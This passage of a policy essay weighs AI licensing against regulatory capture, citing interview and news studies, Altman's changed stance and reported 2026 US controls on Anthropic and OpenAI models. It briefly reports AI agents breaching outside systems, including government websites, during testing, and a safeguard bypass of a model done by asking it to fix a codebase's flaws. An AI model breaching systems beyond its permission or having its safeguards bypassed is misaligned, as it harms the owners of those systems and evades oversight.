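Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a passage Howard quotes, they argue that new capabilities can be unpredictable and hard to understand without intensive testing, so a rule that does not require enough testing before release may fail to stop a dangerous model. They also think sector-specific rules would probably miss some of the most severe risks, and they worry about dangerous models spreading once copied.

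Howard replied that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. His argument is less persuasive now. Lau and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI companies had disclosed cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Testing is technically a use of the model, but it happens before release, so a rule that began at release would miss it.

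Kapoor and Narayanan objected on more practical grounds that malicious developers would ignore the licence. Catching them would take increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres as training got cheaper. If so, the licence would burden only the people who obeyed it. They accepted that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. Supporters could reasonably answer that even a few years would be worthwhile if researchers used them to build defences.

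### Standards without a licence

Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he wrote that licensing is by nature exclusionary. Spectrum licences carried conditions meant to bring fairness and a variety of voices to broadcasting, but the industry gradually got them weakened, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

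A spectrum regulator has to turn some applicants away because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, but an AI regulator could license everyone who passed its tests. The more worrying parallel is that licence conditions could weaken over time, however many licences an AI regulator issued.

Wheeler wanted to keep the safety standards and the new agency from Altman's plan but drop the licence. The standards would concern the effects of AI and apply to every provider. He modelled them on the commission's rule for devices that emit radio signals, which covered even the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. Its maker could design the toy however it liked, provided the signal met the commission's criteria.

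Wheeler's plan removes the need for permission to enter the market, but it could cost small developers more than a licence with a high threshold would. Falcon's developer would pay nothing under a licence that began at $10 million. Under a standard that applied to everyone, it would have to show compliance, and if testing cost $1 million, its costs would rise by the same 44% to 126% as before. The plan is better for small developers only if the tests are cheap, as they can be for a toy's radio signal, or if the agency requires less of them.

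## Did the labs seek licensing to keep competitors out?

People who say a licence would burden small developers often accuse the leading labs of seeking one for that reason. Knowing the labs' motive is less useful than it seems for judging whether to require licences.

A company that makes smoke alarms has an obvious reason to lobby for a law requiring them in rented flats, but the law may still save lives. Similarly, if OpenAI's executives had privately hoped in 2023 that a licence would hold back startups, testing before release might still have caught a dangerous model. And if an application cost $1 million, small developers would have to pay it even if the people who proposed the licence were sincerely afraid of AI.

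Motive matters in practice because legislators depend on the labs for technical information. A lab that wants to exclude rivals has a reason to slant that information, for instance by exaggerating the dangers of open weights.

### What the labs lobby for

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence, whatever the motive. To find out what capture might look like in American AI policy, Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei asked them what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted from it, then showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence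 policy and asked which mattered most.

Most of them feared that capture would make the rules too weak, or prevent any rules at all. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that the labs were doing so. An executive at a US think tank thought developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep competitors out, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. An economist thought the worry made no sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train, since so few firms could afford to compete.

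The executive's reason no longer holds. In May 2025, Altman told senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The economist's reason has held up better, but it applies to firms that train a frontier model from scratch, not to those that adapt someone else's.

A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want a law that codifies what they already do, because it saves them from spending more and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". Anthropic, for example, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety commitments, since 2023. If Congress copied that policy into law, Anthropic would have to change very little, while a new competitor would have to build the same procedures from scratch. This seems to me the most plausible way for a lab to gain from regulation, and it doesn't require anyone to lobby for a particularly strict rule.

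The lobbying that the interviewees described was mostly for looser rules. In Europe, companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Two interviewees independently mentioned Mistral, a French startup, and Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined it and lobbied for an exemption that would have covered the company. Mistral was challenging the American labs, so incumbents are not the only firms that try to change rules in their favor. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which would make public testimony a poor guide to what a lab wants.

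They are also suspicious of some of the accusers, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, because a company that will benefit from having no regulation has good reason to describe regulation as capture. That interest does not make Delangue wrong about licences, just as OpenAI's interests did not make Altman wrong.

The sample was small and not random. Nobody in it worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the study reports what informed outsiders believed about the companies' aims. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes capture hard to identify even with good evidence. If a licensing requirement stops startups, somebody who cares most about competition could call it capture, while somebody who cares most about preventing harm might consider it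 justified.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials, and counted 249 instances in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

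They also recorded the arguments people used to justify the industry's position. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the 11 recurring arguments is a case for stricter rules.

That is weaker evidence against the moat theory than it looks. The Reuters sample starts in October 2023, five months after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. The list of mechanisms also has no separate entry for seeking a strict rule to block rivals, so any such effort would count as lobbying. Birhane and colleagues had two people label each article. Before discussing their answers, the two chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also count breaking privacy or copyright law as a mechanism of capture, though a company can break a law without influencing anyone who writes laws.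 They do not claim to measure how much capture there is or what causes it.

Both studies suggest that AI companies mostly push for weaker rules, which makes an industry-wide campaign for strict licensing unlikely. Neither can show what OpenAI wanted in May 2023.

### Altman's change of mind

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, chairman Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the country to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that would approve models in advance.

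The question was leading, and Altman spent most of his answer on training data, chips and data centres. When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether the companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also warned against requiring approval in advance. Microsoft could have afforded almost any licence fee, so if licensing was valuable mainly for keeping competitors out, Smith had as much reason as anyone to want it.

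This could mean that licensing was never a settled strategy for excluding rivals. OpenAI had far more customers to protect in 2025 than in 2023, so if it had wanted to exclude rivals, it would have been unlikely to call its own licensing proposal disastrous. The 2023 proposal was also vague and meant for future systems, which would have been an odd way to stop competitors at the time.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI followed its interests as politics changed. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was "doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". In 2023 senators of both parties wanted to regulate AI, and a company that offered to help could hope to shape the result. By 2025 the committee's chairman wanted hardly any rules, and that suits a leading lab better than a licence it could lose.

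OpenAI had changed as well. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* that half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. Altman may therefore have had fewer colleagues who wanted a licence for safety reasons.

I find the second explanation more convincing because, two months before the hearing, OpenAI proposed restricting Chinese models, which would have hurt DeepSeek without burdening OpenAI. The company still wanted government action against a competitor, but it no longer wanted a rule that would bind OpenAI too. Even so, opportunism in 2025 doesn't prove there was a plan in 2023 to exclude startups.

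### The controls of 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. The labs had not asked for these controls. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry had relied heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the change, and that some people in it now wished for Biden-style regulation.

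Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose the partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this framework authorises a mandatory licence.

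Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

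The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

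On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told users that the limited release was "bad news" and that the government had requested it. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, so the two articles are not independent support for that view. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, published much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

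The label is only partly right. Anthropic did not need permission to launch Fable 5, and the government stepped in afterwards. OpenAI agreed to a request. The order of events makes the arrangement resemble a licence, since any lab that received a request after 12 June knew what the government could do if it refused. But developers could not look up which models the 2026 controls covered, what tests were required or how to appeal, all of which a licensing law would normally specify.

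### Who paid

The immediate harm fell on the companies that licensing was supposed to protect. Anthropic's best models were offline for nearly three weeks, and the wide release of GPT-5.6 was about two weeks late. Their customers were harmed too, including startups that had built products on Fable and suddenly had to find another model. None of the known actions in June targeted a small developer.

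But a setback for one leading lab can help another. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable was unavailable, and some of Anthropic's customers presumably switched to it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions might also give Chinese developers an advantage.

Small firms will find some costs harder to bear. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A large company can add a nationality check to the systems it already uses to verify customers, but a startup may have to buy one.

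The problem is worse for open weights. Anthropic could obey the order by switching off its servers, but, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer can't control weights it has already published. If the same order arrived before publication, the developer would have to check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the model and everyone they passed it on to. Since that is impractical, an order that cost a closed lab three weeks of sales could prevent an open release altogether, even if the officials who wrote it had never considered open models.

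OpenAI's experience suggests that this kind of discretion favours companies with access to the government. The company had previewed its plans and its model's abilities to officials, knew whom to negotiate with, and got approval within two weeks. A startup with no staff in Washington would first have to find out whether the unpublished framework applied to it. The Center for American Progress also raises a hypothetical abuse in which a president holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps that of a company in which his family has invested.

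Anthropic had access too. Before launching Fable, it worked with the US government for weeks to test the model's safeguards. But it had also been fighting the administration since February over military use of its models. A writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the export controls were part of that fight rather than a response to real alarm about the model. This is a guess about motive, with the same weaknesses as guesses about Altman's. If it is right, though, the White House's goodwill matters more than access, and a large company can lose that goodwill as easily as a small one.

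During the shutdown, Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. This may have been sincere, since the company was defending a power that had just been used against it. It was also in Anthropic's interest, because almost any written procedure would have been better than the letter it received. The 2026 controls have given the labs a new reason to support a licensing law, as protection from the government.

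### The open-weight gap

Congress has not passed a licensing law, so nobody can yet measure how one would affect competition. The nearest thing to a market indicator is how far open models trail closed ones. A hypothetical example would be the best open-weight model trailing the best closed one by about three months.

Both sides could use that figure. An opponent of licensing could say that open developers have nearly caught up without a licence and that a new rule would put this at risk. A supporter could say that whatever the leading labs wanted in 2023, they failed to keep competitors out. But the figure would measure the gap without a licensing law, so it couldn't show how large the gap would be with one. The controls of June 2026 were too brief and too narrow to show that either.

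The gap is also a poor measure of who can compete. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, so the strength of its open-weight Llama models does not show that a startup or a university could match them. DeepSeek is in China, where an American licensing requirement would not have applied. Such a requirement might hold back American open models without changing the overall gap, as long as the best open model came from China.

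Better evidence would come from developers close to a legal threshold. If Congress passed a licensing law and companies began stopping their training runs just below the threshold, that would suggest the licence was deterring them. Researchers could also compare how long different applicants waited. If everyone waited three months, the leading labs' lead over open developers would stay roughly the same. But if OpenAI waited two weeks and an open developer waited three months, a three-month lead would grow to about five and a half months.
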